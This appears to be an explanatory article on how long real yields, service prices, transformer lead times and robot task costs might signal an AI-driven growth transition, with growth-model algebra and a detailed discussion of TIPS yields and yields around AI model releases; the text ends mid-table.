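# Indicators of an AI-driven growth transition: long real yields, service prices, transformer lead times and robot task costs

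## What an automation-driven growth transition is, and what makes an indicator of it useful

An automation-driven growth transition is a lasting rise in economic growth to several times its usual rate because machines replace labour in most production. No country has gone through one. Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, and neither electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics nor the computer changed that trend for long. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks it "distinctly possible" that AI will be the exception, though he expects the acceleration to be slow.

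Forecasts differ so widely on the size and date of any acceleration in growth that growth figures may not show for years which forecasts are right. Long-term interest rates, service prices, delivery times for heavy electrical equipment and the cost of work done by robots are of interest because they might move sooner. How each should move depends on how replacing workers could change the growth rate.

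### A higher level or a higher growth rate

Economists commonly describe production with an equation that links output, Y, to the stock of capital, K (machines, buildings, software), and the amount of labour, L:

Y = K^a L^(1−a)

Here a is a number between zero and one that measures how much capital contributes. If labour is fixed at 1 and a is 0.4, one unit of capital yields one unit of output, two units yield 1.32, and four yield 1.74. Each new machine adds less than the one before because the same people have to run more machines.

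Suppose this economy invests 20 percent of its output each year, while 5 percent of its capital wears out. Capital grows by 15 percent in the first year, but growth slows as capital accumulates and stops at about ten units, where yearly investment just replaces what wears out. Investing 30 percent instead would make output at the stopping point 31 percent higher, but growth would still stop. Further growth has to come from technology that makes each worker more productive. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put that growth at about 2 percent a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution.

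Suppose instead that machines can do everything workers do, including the building of more machines. Labour no longer limits anything, and the equation becomes

Y = AK

where A is, in Trammell and Korinek's reading, the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If s is the saving rate and d the rate at which capital wears out, capital and output both grow at the rate sA − d. With A at 1 and the other figures as before, that is 0.20 × 1 − 0.05, or 15 percent, and it stays at 15 percent however much capital there is. Output doubles about every five years.

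| Capital | Output, K^0.4 L^0.6 | Yearly growth of capital | Output, AK | Yearly growth of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 15% | 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 1.32 | 8.2% | 2 | 15% |
| 4 | 1.74 | 3.7% | 4 | 15% |
| 8 | 2.30 | 0.7% | 8 | 15% |

The second economy keeps growing even if nobody invents anything. If people invent better machines, A rises and so does the growth rate. But Y = AK does not guarantee fast growth. With A at 0.35, the same economy grows by 2 percent a year, no faster than the United States does now. Fast growth requires machines that can both replace workers and quickly produce more machines, and arguments about what AI will be able to do tend to cover only whether it can replace workers.

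A real economy would probably fall somewhere between the two equations, since land and minerals stay scarce even when labour does not. Trammell and Korinek consider a case where land earns a fixed 5 percent of income and machines take over all the work. Long-run growth then equals the rate of technical progress divided by one minus capital's share of income. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, growth is 1.5 percent when the capital share is a third, roughly its level today, and 20 percent when it is 95 percent. This result assumes that land's share stays at 5 percent. If production cannot easily use less land per machine, land's share rises and growth eventually stalls.

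Automating research alone would probably have a weaker effect on growth. New ideas get harder to find as knowledge advances, and on the estimates that Trammell and Korinek consider most standard, automated research with a constant population would not sustain even steady exponential growth. They also give reasons why these estimates might be too low for AI. The case for a growth transition is therefore firmer when it rests on automating the production of ordinary goods and services, much of which is physical work.

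### What "transformative" means

Writers often call AI that would bring this about "transformative". The term goes back to the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which in its 2016 *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* defined it by "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encounter this definition misunderstand it, partly because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" is so common. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* documents that some authors use the term for changes on the scale of electricity, while others use it only for changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The difference matters here because American growth stayed at 2 percent when electricity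 arrived, so AI could be transformative in the electricity sense without any growth transition.

One benchmark for the stronger sense of a growth transition is a tenfold gain in productivity, which Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* takes as roughly what the Industrial Revolution delivered. At 2 percent growth a year, a gain of that size takes about 116 years, and at 15 percent it takes 16 or 17. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out three scenarios for the years to 2030. Output grows in 2030 by 2.4 percent in the "modest" scenario, 5.4 percent in the "substantial" one and 15.4 percent in the "extreme" one. The paper assigns no probabilities to them.

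### The tasks machines cannot do

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed standard growth models and found that they predict explosive growth once AI can replace people in most or all tasks. The main doubt is about the "most or all" condition, because production consists of many tasks that depend on one another. If machines do some of them superbly while people do the rest at the old pace, the tasks left to people limit output. Economists call these tasks bottlenecks or weak links. Jones observes that a computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive because someone must still decide what to compute.

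How tight the limit is depends on the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, which measures how readily more of one task can make up for less of another. Below 1, tasks are complements, and no amount of one can stand in for a missing other. Suppose machines make the output of some tasks unlimited, tasks that account for a share x of the economy, and people carry on with the others as before. Total output then rises at most by the factor

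(1 / (1 − x))^(σ / (1 − σ))

With σ at 0.5, this is 1/(1 − x), the rule of thumb in Windows on Theory. If software, which is 2 percent of the economy, became free and unlimited, the country would be about 2 percent richer. Automating half of everything would double output. With σ at 0.2, though, automating half adds only 19 percent. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports the same figure from Jones for a case in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs. The estimate therefore depends heavily on σ, which economists do not know well. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and mention published estimates above and below 1.

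*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) simulates an economy with weak links, using a model fitted to American data since 1950. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its numbers may change. Its slow result also depends on how fast the last tasks are automated. The model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) gives that result some support, because people in it keep a long tail of tasks for a long time when using machines for them is not worth the cost. But the tail lasts that long only while the stock of capital is fixed. Once capital accumulates, the same model produces explosive growth.

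A good reply to the bottleneck objection is that a capped gain can still arrive fast. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* accepts that the slowest task governs growth in the long run, but argues that partial automation can still cause a temporary surge. The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues is an example. AI affects only 30 percent of the economy's tasks by 2030 and σ is 0.5, yet growth passes 15 percent because they assume the change happens within a few years. Such a surge need not last, so it would not be a growth transition in the sense used here. It would look much like the start of one, however, and it's doubtful that any early indicator could distinguish the two.

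The objection still helps in choosing what to watch. Scores on AI tests measure the tasks that are improving fastest, but the pace of the whole economy depends on the tasks that lag, such as care, repairs, construction and manual work. In the full-automation scenario of *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), physical capital replaces human labor as the bottleneck, which is a reason to watch the supply of heavy equipment.

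### Why not simply wait for GDP

Economists sort indicators by timing. A leading indicator moves before the event it is used to detect, a coincident indicator moves with it, and a lagging indicator moves afterwards. For ordinary recessions, building permits lead, industrial production coincides, and the average length of unemployment lags. An indicator that leads one kind of event may lag another. The Conference Board, an American business research group, counts service price inflation among its lagging indicators of the business cycle, but service prices could either lead or lag a growth transition. Here, "leading" means moving before output growth accelerates.

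GDP, the total output of an economy, is a coincident indicator by definition, but it is published late. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis usually releases its first estimate about a month after a quarter ends, when many surveys and tax records are still missing. It revises that estimate twice over the next two months and again in yearly updates, and it revises the whole series more thoroughly about every five years. Productivity is output divided by hours worked, so errors in either figure affect it.

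Some of the lateness comes from how firms adopt technology, rather than from statistical offices. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson on a "productivity J-curve". A firm that adopts a broad new technology first spends heavily on reorganising and retraining its staff. National accounts largely fail to count this spending as investment, so measured productivity can fall at first and rise only when the spending pays off.

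Noise also delays detection. Suppose yearly growth has a standard deviation of two percentage points, roughly the American figure since the Second World War. It would then take about sixteen years of data to distinguish average growth of 3 percent from 2 percent, using the customary margin of two standard errors. A jump from 2 to 6 percent would show within a year or two. GDP can therefore confirm a large transition but is poorly suited to detecting its beginning.

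### Weighing an observation

Statisticians use the likelihood ratio to measure how much an observation should change someone's mind. Here, it is the probability of the observation if the transition is under way, divided by its probability if not. If a certain rise in interest rates has a 60 percent chance of occurring during a transition and a 20 percent chance otherwise, its likelihood ratio is 3. Someone who gave the transition a 10 percent chance beforehand (odds of 1 to 9) should move to odds of 3 to 9, or 25 percent. If the rise does not occur, the ratio is 40 percent divided by 80 percent, or one half, and the same person should lower their estimate from 10 percent to about 5 percent.

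A ratio near 1 means that the observation is worth almost nothing, however striking it looks. Much of today's macroeconomic data is in this position. The three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues start from the same readings in mid-2026, and almost all of the divergence between them comes after 2027. Quiet figures for employment and output now are about equally likely under each, and the authors say that none of the three can yet be ruled out. (Several weak observations may add up to something stronger, but only if they do not share a cause.)

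### Four qualities to ask for

Theory should let us predict, before the data arrive, which way an indicator will move in a transition. Otherwise any movement will pass as confirmation. Wages, the most obvious candidate, fail this test. Trammell and Korinek show that they may rise or fall under full automation, depending on scarce resources and on which kinds of technology improve. Cunningham (2025) complained in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* that there were many projects to collect data on AI's effects but few theories of how each measure should move, and that people without an explicit theory end up relying on an implicit one.

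A useful indicator should move early. Prices that depend on expectations can do this, as can orders for equipment that takes years to build and the costs that determine whether a firm will automate a job. The same essay by Cunningham favours measures of cost-efficiency because they change before employment and other economic outcomes do. The tests that the economist William Nordhaus drew from the national accounts have a clearer expected direction than most indicators, but the accounts record what has already happened.

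A useful indicator should have few causes other than the transition, and its response to the transition should be large enough to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, with growth above 15 percent, the net return on capital rises only from 6.5 to 8.3 percent. It does not rise at all if capital is very easy to add, and it reaches 10.3 percent if capital is hard to add. The size of the expected signal is also uncertain because their model leaves out the link from growth to the return on capital, and they warn that including it could raise the return substantially.

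The data should also be trustworthy. That depends on who collects them, whether the method stays the same from year to year, how much the figures are later revised, and whether the publisher has something to sell. A market price that anyone can check each day is much more trustworthy than a manufacturer's estimate of its own product's performance.

No available series has all four qualities, but four are worth following because they come from different parts of the economy. The first, from the capital market, is the long-term real yield, the yearly return on a long-term bond after inflation, which should reflect the growth investors expect. The second, from the prices of labour-heavy output, is the services CPI, the part of the US consumer price index that covers services such as rent, medical care, repairs and haircuts. It helps indicate whether work that has long resisted automation is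 getting cheaper. The third, from physical supply, is the lead time for electrical transformers, which change voltage between power plants, the grid and users. This is the wait from order to delivery for equipment that any large expansion of computing or robot factories would need. The fourth, from manual labour, is the robot task cost, the full cost of one physical task successfully completed by a robot, including supervision, repairs and failures. A firm can compare this with the wage of the person who does the task now.

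## Long real yields: why expected growth should raise them, and where they stand

In January 2023, long-term interest rates in rich countries were still low by historical standards. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that this was evidence against forecasts of imminent transformative AI, and they turned the post into an academic draft later that year.

Someone who lends money for thirty years gives up spending now in return for spending later. People who expect to be much richer or dead by then have less reason to do this. If many investors expected rapid growth or human extinction, they would save less and try to borrow more, and the real yield would have to rise until enough people were willing to lend. Real yields were low in 2022, so either investors thought transformative AI was decades away, or they were badly wrong and anyone who knew better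 could profit greatly.

How much this proves depends on how far yields should rise, and that takes some algebra.

### The interest-rate equation

A person can spend one more dollar today or lend it for a year at the real rate r. With continuous compounding, lending returns e^r dollars of the same purchasing power. Three things reduce what those dollars are worth to the lender now. The lender is impatient, which multiplies the value by e^(−ρ). They may not live to spend the money, and if h is the yearly risk of extinction, the chance of survival is e^(−h). If their consumption grows by G over the year, an extra dollar matters less to them, by a factor of e^(−γG).

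The number γ measures how fast extra spending loses its value as people get richer. At γ = 1, someone who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much, and at γ = 2, a quarter as much. People with a high γ therefore strongly dislike uneven consumption, such as being poor in one year and rich in another.

The interest rate settles where people are indifferent between spending the dollar and lending it:

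1 = e^(r − ρ − h) × E[e^(−γG)]

Here E[...] is the average over all the growth rates that might occur. If these follow a bell curve with mean g and variance σ², the average equals e^(−γg + ½γ²σ²). (This σ² has nothing to do with the elasticity of substitution, which σ stood for earlier.) Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²σ² + h

In words, the real rate equals impatience, plus expected growth multiplied by the dislike of uneven consumption, minus an allowance for uncertainty, plus the yearly risk of extinction. The uncertainty term is negative because people save more when they might end up poor. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives the same equation but counts extinction risk as part of impatience.

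If impatience is 1 percent a year, γ is 1, the standard deviation of growth is 2 percentage points, and there is no risk of extinction, then growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 1 + 2 − 0.02, or about 3 percent. Growth of 10 percent gives about 11 percent.

| γ | Real rate at 2% growth | Real rate at 10% growth | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 6.0% | 4 points |
| 1 | 3.0% | 11.0% | 8 points |
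| 2 | 4.9% | 20.9% | 16 points |

Economists usually set γ between 0.5 and 5, so the table covers the lower part of the range. Even its smallest figure for fast growth, 6 percent, is higher than any real rate in the data Chow and his co-authors used, which were all below 5 percent. In their own, more extreme example, the good outcome is growth of 30 percent a year, which gives a real rate of 31 percent at γ = 1.

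Greater uncertainty could in principle cancel the rise, but with γ at 1, the standard deviation of yearly growth would have to reach about 40 percentage points to offset a jump in growth from 2 to 10 percent. Each percentage point of yearly extinction risk raises the rate by one point, as does each extra point of growth when γ is 1. A high real yield alone therefore doesn't show whether investors expect a boom or a catastrophe.

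### Why a modest probability barely moves a long bond

The table assumes that investors firmly expect 10 percent growth, but few people do. Most forecasts give only some probability of fast growth by a given date, which affects long bond yields much less than one might guess.

Take a bond that pays one dollar of constant purchasing power at date T. Its price today is an average of what that dollar will be worth to its holder across all possible futures. Now suppose there is a chance p that the dollar will be worth nothing. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, describe two ways this could happen: everyone is dead, or everyone already has all they could want. Either way the bond is worth only 1 − p times what it would otherwise be. Spread over T years, this raises the yield by

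−ln(1 − p) / T

| Chance p that money is worth nothing at date T | Added to the 10-year yield | Added to the 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

A one-in-five chance of even the most extreme change in the world economy thus adds only 0.7 points to a 30-year yield. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance of 10 percent growth for thirty years, with 2 percent growth otherwise. Average expected growth is then 3.6 percent. Putting that average into the equation with γ = 1 would imply a 1.6-point rise in the yield, but the yield rises by just under 0.7 points because nearly all of the bond's price comes from the futures with 2 percent growth. A dollar in the fast-growing future is already worth very little to its holder, and making that future even richer cannot push the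 dollar's value below zero.

The forum post reports much bigger numbers. Its model assumes 1.8 percent growth until transformative AI arrives, then an 85 percent chance of 30 percent growth and a 15 percent chance of extinction. The resulting 30-year real rate depends mainly on when transformative AI arrives.

| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
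| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

The last two rows are higher than the 2.3 points the formula gives for an even chance because they also include the chance that transformative AI arrives after 2027. The post assumes that if it has not arrived by then, it remains just as likely in every following year, which makes the chance over thirty years about 98 percent. Someone who thought there was an even chance by 2027 and none afterwards should expect 2.3 points. The very high predicted yields therefore follow only for people who are nearly certain that transformative AI will arrive within the life of the bond and are unsure only of the year.

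In this model, how the change turns out has little effect on interest rates. Moving the probability of extinction from 0 to 100 percent raises the predicted 30-year rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent, because people have little reason to save whether they expect to die or to become much richer.

Comparing yields at different maturities gives some idea of when investors expect faster growth. A 20 percent chance of faster growth, concentrated in the next ten years, would add three times as much to the 10-year yield as to the 30-year yield. The same chance concentrated in the 2040s would barely change the 10-year yield.

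### Where the data come from

An ordinary bond pays fixed sums, so its yield combines the real return with expected inflation. For most of history, economists had to estimate expected inflation and subtract it. They usually did this by projecting past inflation forward, and they were often wrong. Inflation-linked bonds make that estimate unnecessary. The US Treasury has issued them since 1997 as Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS. Their payments rise with the consumer price index, so their market yield is a real yield.

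The Federal Reserve publishes daily TIPS yields for maturities of 5, 10, 20 and 30 years. It also publishes a smooth curve fitted to the yields of all TIPS in the market, which gives the real rate for any maturity up to 20 years, with data from 1999. The 30-year series begins in February 2010, when the Treasury resumed issuing 30-year TIPS after a gap of several years. The Bank of England publishes a similar curve for index-linked gilts, which are inflation-linked British government bonds, with 10-year rates going back to 1985. These data come from actual trades and, unlike GDP, are not revised months later.

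TIPS yields reflect more than expected growth. They include a term premium, the extra yield investors ask for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones, which can rise when investors become less sure about future interest rates even if they expect the same growth as before. They also include some compensation for TIPS being harder to sell quickly than ordinary Treasury bonds. In the autumn of 2008, when investors were selling whatever they could, the 10-year TIPS yield climbed to around 3 percent, though investors were not expecting a boom. TIPS also repay at least their original value even if prices fall, which makes them slightly more valuable than a pure real bond.

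British real yields are harder to interpret. Index-linked gilts follow the retail prices index, which usually shows higher inflation than the consumer price index, so a given quoted yield is worth more to its holder than the same yield on TIPS. British pension schemes also buy long index-linked gilts to match the pensions they have promised, with little regard to price.

Chow and his co-authors judge that these distortions are probably small, which would be true if yields were 5 or 10 percentage points above normal. But a 20 percent chance of a transition adds less than one percentage point to a 30-year yield, and an ordinary change in the term premium can be just as large.

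### Whether growth moves yields in practice

To test the link, Chow and his co-authors compared ten-year real interest rates with growth forecasts from Consensus Economics, a firm that asks professional forecasters in 89 countries what growth and inflation they expect over the next ten years. For up to fourteen countries, they used the yields on inflation-linked bonds. For the rest, they subtracted forecasters' expected inflation from the yield on an ordinary bond. They also removed an estimate of default risk, which matters a great deal for poorer countries.

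In the inflation-linked data, with about 400 observations, real yields were about 0.6 percentage points higher for each extra point of expected growth, compared with only 0.2 in the larger sample of up to 2,000 observations. The researchers trust estimates based on changes over time more than those based on levels, because errors in measuring a country's default risk matter less if they stay the same from one survey to the next. When expected growth rose by one point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of 0.53. This number corresponds to γ in the equation, so the data support the top row of the first table.

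By that estimate, growth of 10 percent instead of 2 would raise real yields by a little over 4 percentage points. This extrapolates far beyond the main results, which leave out cases in which expected growth moved by more than half a percentage point between one survey and the next. With those cases included, the estimates keep their sign and mostly stay significant. Expected growth also explains at most 10 percent of the variation in yields in the tests on changes, so yields nearly always move mainly for other reasons.

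They also compared real yields with growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. Higher yields did precede higher growth. But inflation-linked bonds are so recent that most of these periods overlap, leaving only two or three separate decades of data per country. Populations were ageing throughout, which could have lowered both growth and interest rates. In the 2023 draft, they planned a better test using announcements of valuable patents as a source of surprise changes in expected growth, but that section was unfinished.

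Other economists have found a weak or even negative link between growth and real rates. According to Andrews and Farboodi, these studies used shorter-term rates, other measures of inflation, or both, and the June 2026 version of the paper by Chow and his co-authors still finds a positive relationship. The choice of maturity could well explain the disagreement. When a central bank raises interest rates to fight inflation, growth slows, so over a year or two high real rates tend to go with low growth. Over decades, once prices and wages have adjusted, causation should run from growth to interest rates.

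There is no direct evidence on how extinction risk affects saving. The closest evidence comes from individuals whose life expectancy changed. In Malawi, people in areas that received a new AIDS treatment could expect to live longer, and they saved more and spent more on education. This supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect would be across a whole economy.

### The low yields of 2021 and 2022

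In the autumn of 2021 the United Kingdom sold a 50-year index-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4 percent. A buyer who held it to maturity would get back about 30 percent of the original purchasing power, as measured by the retail prices index. In the United States the 30-year real yield rose from −0.4 percent at the start of 2022 to 1.6 percent at the end, and averaged 0.7 percent over the year. The 10-year real yield was below −1 percent in March and also ended the year at 1.6 percent.

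Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years and did not consider it especially likely within thirty to fifty. They compared the 1.6 percent with their model, in which the 30-year rate would be 2.8 percent if transformative AI were impossible and 5.9 percent if it had a 45 percent chance of arriving by 2043. Even the 2.8 percent is well above 1.6 percent. They attribute this to the model's simplicity and rely on the difference of about three points between the model's two rates instead of their level, which seems right.

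The argument is strong against the shortest timelines but weak against more moderate forecasts. If investors had thought there was an even chance of transformative AI by 2032, with the odds staying as high afterwards, yields should have been 6.5 percentage points higher, more than any plausible term premium could have offset. A 20 percent chance by 2043 would have raised yields by only about one point, and the 30-year yield moved by two points in 2022 alone. The researchers attributed that move to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

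### Objections

*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), published on economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok's blog *Marginal Revolution*, objects to the theory itself on the grounds that "economic growth" is not really one thing. Work by the economist Philip Trammell, which Chow and colleagues discuss, shows most clearly why this could matter. If growth consists of more of the same goods, people tire of them, an extra dollar loses its value, and the equation holds. If growth consists of new goods, an extra dollar may stay as valuable as ever, because there is always something new to spend it on. Real yields would then stay flat however fast the economy grew. Someone who expected to be able to buy an extra twenty years of healthy life in 2050 might save more today rather than less.

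Something similar happens if people care only about how much they have compared with others. When everyone gets richer together, they don't feel richer, so they have no reason to save less.

Neither case is likely to hold completely. People do care about absolute comfort, and part of any boom would consist of cheaper versions of what they already buy, especially in the transition considered here, where machines take over the production of ordinary goods and services. The objection still means that γ could be much lower for AI-driven growth than for the growth in the survey data, and nobody has a good way to estimate how much lower.

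Another objection is that investors may not have thought about artificial general intelligence. Few bond traders in 2022 had an opinion on it. The forum post argues that only some well-funded investors would need to notice. It estimates that if real rates ought to be three percentage points higher, investors could have made at least a trillion dollars by betting against US Treasury bonds. It also gives examples of market prices that reflected a surprising amount of information. Judging by share prices after the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, investors seem to have identified the responsible contractor long before any official finding.

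These examples are not very reassuring. In the Challenger case, the facts already existed, some people knew them, and a trader could expect to profit within months. None of this is true of a forecast of unprecedented growth decades away. The post itself lists tests of how well markets forecast over long horizons among the research still to be done. However, ignorance was a much better explanation in 2022 than in 2026. By now investors have put enormous sums into AI companies, and Andrews and Farboodi found that Treasury yields moved around the release dates of major AI models, although the yields fell.

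A third difficulty is that traders who are right may be unable to profit in time. Someone who thinks yields are too low can borrow long-term bonds, sell them, and buy them back at a lower price once yields have risen. But if other investors change their minds only when the transition is obvious, the trader may have to wait fifteen years and cover losses in the meantime. The prospects that should raise yields also make the bet less attractive, because the profit will hardly matter if AI makes everyone rich and there will be none to collect if AI kills everyone overnight.

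The forum post has two answers. First, the market would fail to correct itself in time only if AI took off very suddenly and investors were very slow to anticipate it. Second, people who expect either outcome don't need the market to correct itself, because they can borrow cheaply and spend the money now. Someone who gives humanity a 50 percent chance of surviving the year expects to repay only half of an interest-free loan.

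Both answers work better for extreme beliefs than for moderate ones. Few people can borrow for thirty years at close to the government's rate, whatever they believe. If a trader correctly believes that the 30-year yield leaves out a 20 percent chance of a transition, the yield should rise by 0.7 percentage points when the market catches up. A fund of long TIPS loses about 20 percent of its value for each point, so shorting it would earn the trader roughly 15 percent, once, at an unknown date. Meanwhile, in a year like 2022, the same fund can move 40 percent in either direction for unrelated reasons. Not many professionals would take that bet. Yields would plausibly reflect an even chance of a transition within ten years, but a 20 percent chance over thirty could go unpriced for a long time.

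### A race for wealth, and the opposite prediction

The equation treats all households as one. But when AI takes over people's work, the wages they used to earn go to whoever controls the machines, and households may save to gain a share of that control.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models such a race. Households do not know when AI will replace all human labour, but they share a forecast, based on the estimates of the researcher Ajeya Cotra or of the forecasting site Metaculus. When it does, households gain control of the new AI workers according to how much capital they own. In the baseline case, a household with 10 percent more capital gets 10 percent more AI labour, and annual productivity growth jumps from 1.8 to 30 percent.

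Each household therefore wants to be richer than the others when AI labour arrives. They all save more and consume less in the meantime, but none gets ahead. The extra saving lowers the return on machines and buildings. It would normally lower the interest rate on bonds too, but in this model that rate rises because only capital gives a household a claim on AI labour. Households will hold bonds only if the interest makes up for the claim they give up. One-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without this competition to save.

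No government bond market shows anything like this, so either investors do not share these forecasts or the race does not work as described. The result depends on bonds not counting as wealth when AI labour is shared out. If households could sell their Treasury bonds beforehand and buy shares in an AI company, or if politicians divided the gains according to total wealth, bonds would not need to pay more than capital, and the interest rate would fall along with the return on machines. The model is most useful as a warning that who gains from AI can matter as much for interest rates as how fast the economy grows.

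A later model by the same economist makes the point more strongly, because it predicts that safe interest rates fall as growth rises. In the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, the interest rate on safe bonds falls almost to zero, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to more than 20. According to Andrews and Farboodi, this happens because AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds may see their wages lose value, so they expect to be poorer and save more.

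The 2023 forum post argued that inequality was a minor problem because asset prices reflect the wishes of the people who own most of the wealth, and if those people expect to become extremely rich, their reluctance to save will determine the interest rate. This is reasonable if the rich trade government bonds freely and treat them mainly as a way to save, but it fails if they keep almost everything in shares and leave the bonds to more cautious people, pension funds and foreign central banks. Which is closer to the truth is an empirical question, and for now the direction in which real yields should move is in some doubt. The standard prediction of a rise still has more support, since it holds in most of the models that Chow and his co-authors reviewed and agrees with the survey data. But flat or falling yields can no longer safely be treated as proof that investors expect nothing unusual.

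### Real yields in 2026

The 30-year real yield in the United States was 2.75 percent on 31 March 2026, according to Basil Halperin in a podcast interview recorded that day (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). He called it the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the historical range. Real yields were higher in 2000, during the last technology boom.

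The yield had risen by a little over three percentage points since the beginning of 2022. Roughly two of those points came during 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of that November, so AI can hardly have caused most of the increase. The other 1.15 points came between the end of 2022 and March 2026. If the prospect of a transition explained all of this later rise, the formula for a modest probability would put the chance of one within thirty years at about 29 percent, or higher if the transition meant fast growth instead of unlimited abundance or extinction. The estimate would be lower if anything else contributed to the rise.

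Long real yields could have risen for several other reasons. Halperin attributes the rise since the pandemic mainly to monetary policy, as central banks raised rates to bring inflation down. Higher policy rates can directly explain only part of the rise. If investors expect the central bank to keep real short-term rates one percentage point higher for five years, the expected average over thirty years rises by only a sixth of a point. Central banks probably affected long yields more by ending their large purchases of government bonds, which had been holding the term premium down.

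Government deficits affect yields through the same premium. The United States has been borrowing heavily even in years of low unemployment. Investors may ask for a higher yield to hold the additional bonds, or because they worry about how the government will eventually pay. AI complicates this explanation, since faster growth would bring in more tax revenue. Andrews and Farboodi cite work by Howard Kung and colleagues, who suggest that good news about AI lowers Treasury yields for this reason.

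Oil is a less convincing explanation for the 30-year yield. The war in the Middle East had disrupted supplies by the time of the interview, but higher oil prices first raise inflation, and TIPS compensate their holders for inflation. Real yields could rise if central banks respond by raising interest rates, though mostly at short maturities. Higher oil prices also make oil-importing countries poorer, which should lower real yields.

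Demand for capital is the hardest influence on real yields to separate from an AI-driven growth transition, because it would be part of one. Companies are borrowing to build data centres, and Halperin cites a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion. He thinks borrowing for data centres is probably already pushing up interest rates. It would do so whether or not the investment pays off, and even if lenders had no opinion about the future of AI, because technology companies are competing for their money.

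Halperin reads the 2.75 percent as evidence against growth of 30 percent, or even 10 percent, in the near future. He does not think interest rates could reveal much about growth of 5 percent, and the survey estimates support this view. In those estimates, yields rise by about half a point for each point of expected growth. An increase in growth from 2 to 5 percent would therefore add about 1.6 points to yields if investors were certain of it, and about 0.3 points if they gave it a one-in-five chance.

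## Bond yields around AI model releases

Central banks, budget deficits and ordinary investment all affect long real yields, so it is hard to tell from their level what investors expect of AI. A change over a few weeks is easier to interpret if investors learned something about AI in those weeks and other news was much as usual. Andrews and Farboodi looked at yields around the release dates of major AI models and found that they fall. Under the standard interest-rate equation, yields should rise if a release makes very fast growth or human extinction seem more likely.

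### How the study works

The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. On each date, at least one of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (the maker of Grok) released a major update of its main model. Andrews and Farboodi picked these four companies because their models appeared most often near the top of Arena, a public ranking based on users' choices between pairs of answers.

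The study tracks yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it, about six weeks either way, and repeats the analysis with 15 trading days on each side. The window starts early because some outsiders see new models before the public does. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before its release.

Sixteen of the release dates fall in 2025, so the windows overlap a great deal. The same day may fall ten days after one release and five days before another. The researchers therefore treat each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of all nearby releases and use a regression to estimate the effect for each day of the window. Adding up these daily effects gives the total change around a typical release.

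Yields are always moving, so the total matters only if chance would rarely produce one as large. The permutation test draws fake release dates at random, keeping the actual number in each calendar year, and repeats the calculation 5,000 times. This assumes that the timing of releases within a year is random, which is false if one company hurries out a model because a competitor has just released one. The time-shift test avoids that assumption by keeping the actual release dates and shifting the whole series of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. However, it needs 199 trading days of data after the last release it includes, so it omits the eight most recent dates.

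Andrews and Farboodi classify AI model releases as good or bad news about the speed of AI progress, using a Metaculus question about when the first general AI system will appear. The system has to pass a demanding Turing test, do well on tests of knowledge and have general robotic abilities. They count a release as good news if the median forecast date moved earlier around the release, and as bad news if it moved later. They identify 17 good-news dates and 13 bad-news dates.

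### The size of the fall

Average Treasury yields fell by more than 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after a release. Most of the fall came around good-news releases. The table shows results from the permutation test with 30 days on either side of a release. Each value is the probability of a change at least as extreme as the observed one if releases had no effect.

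| Maturity | Treasuries, all releases | TIPS, all releases | Treasuries, good news | TIPS, good news | Treasuries, bad news | TIPS, bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.11 | – | 0.08 | – | 0.73 | – |
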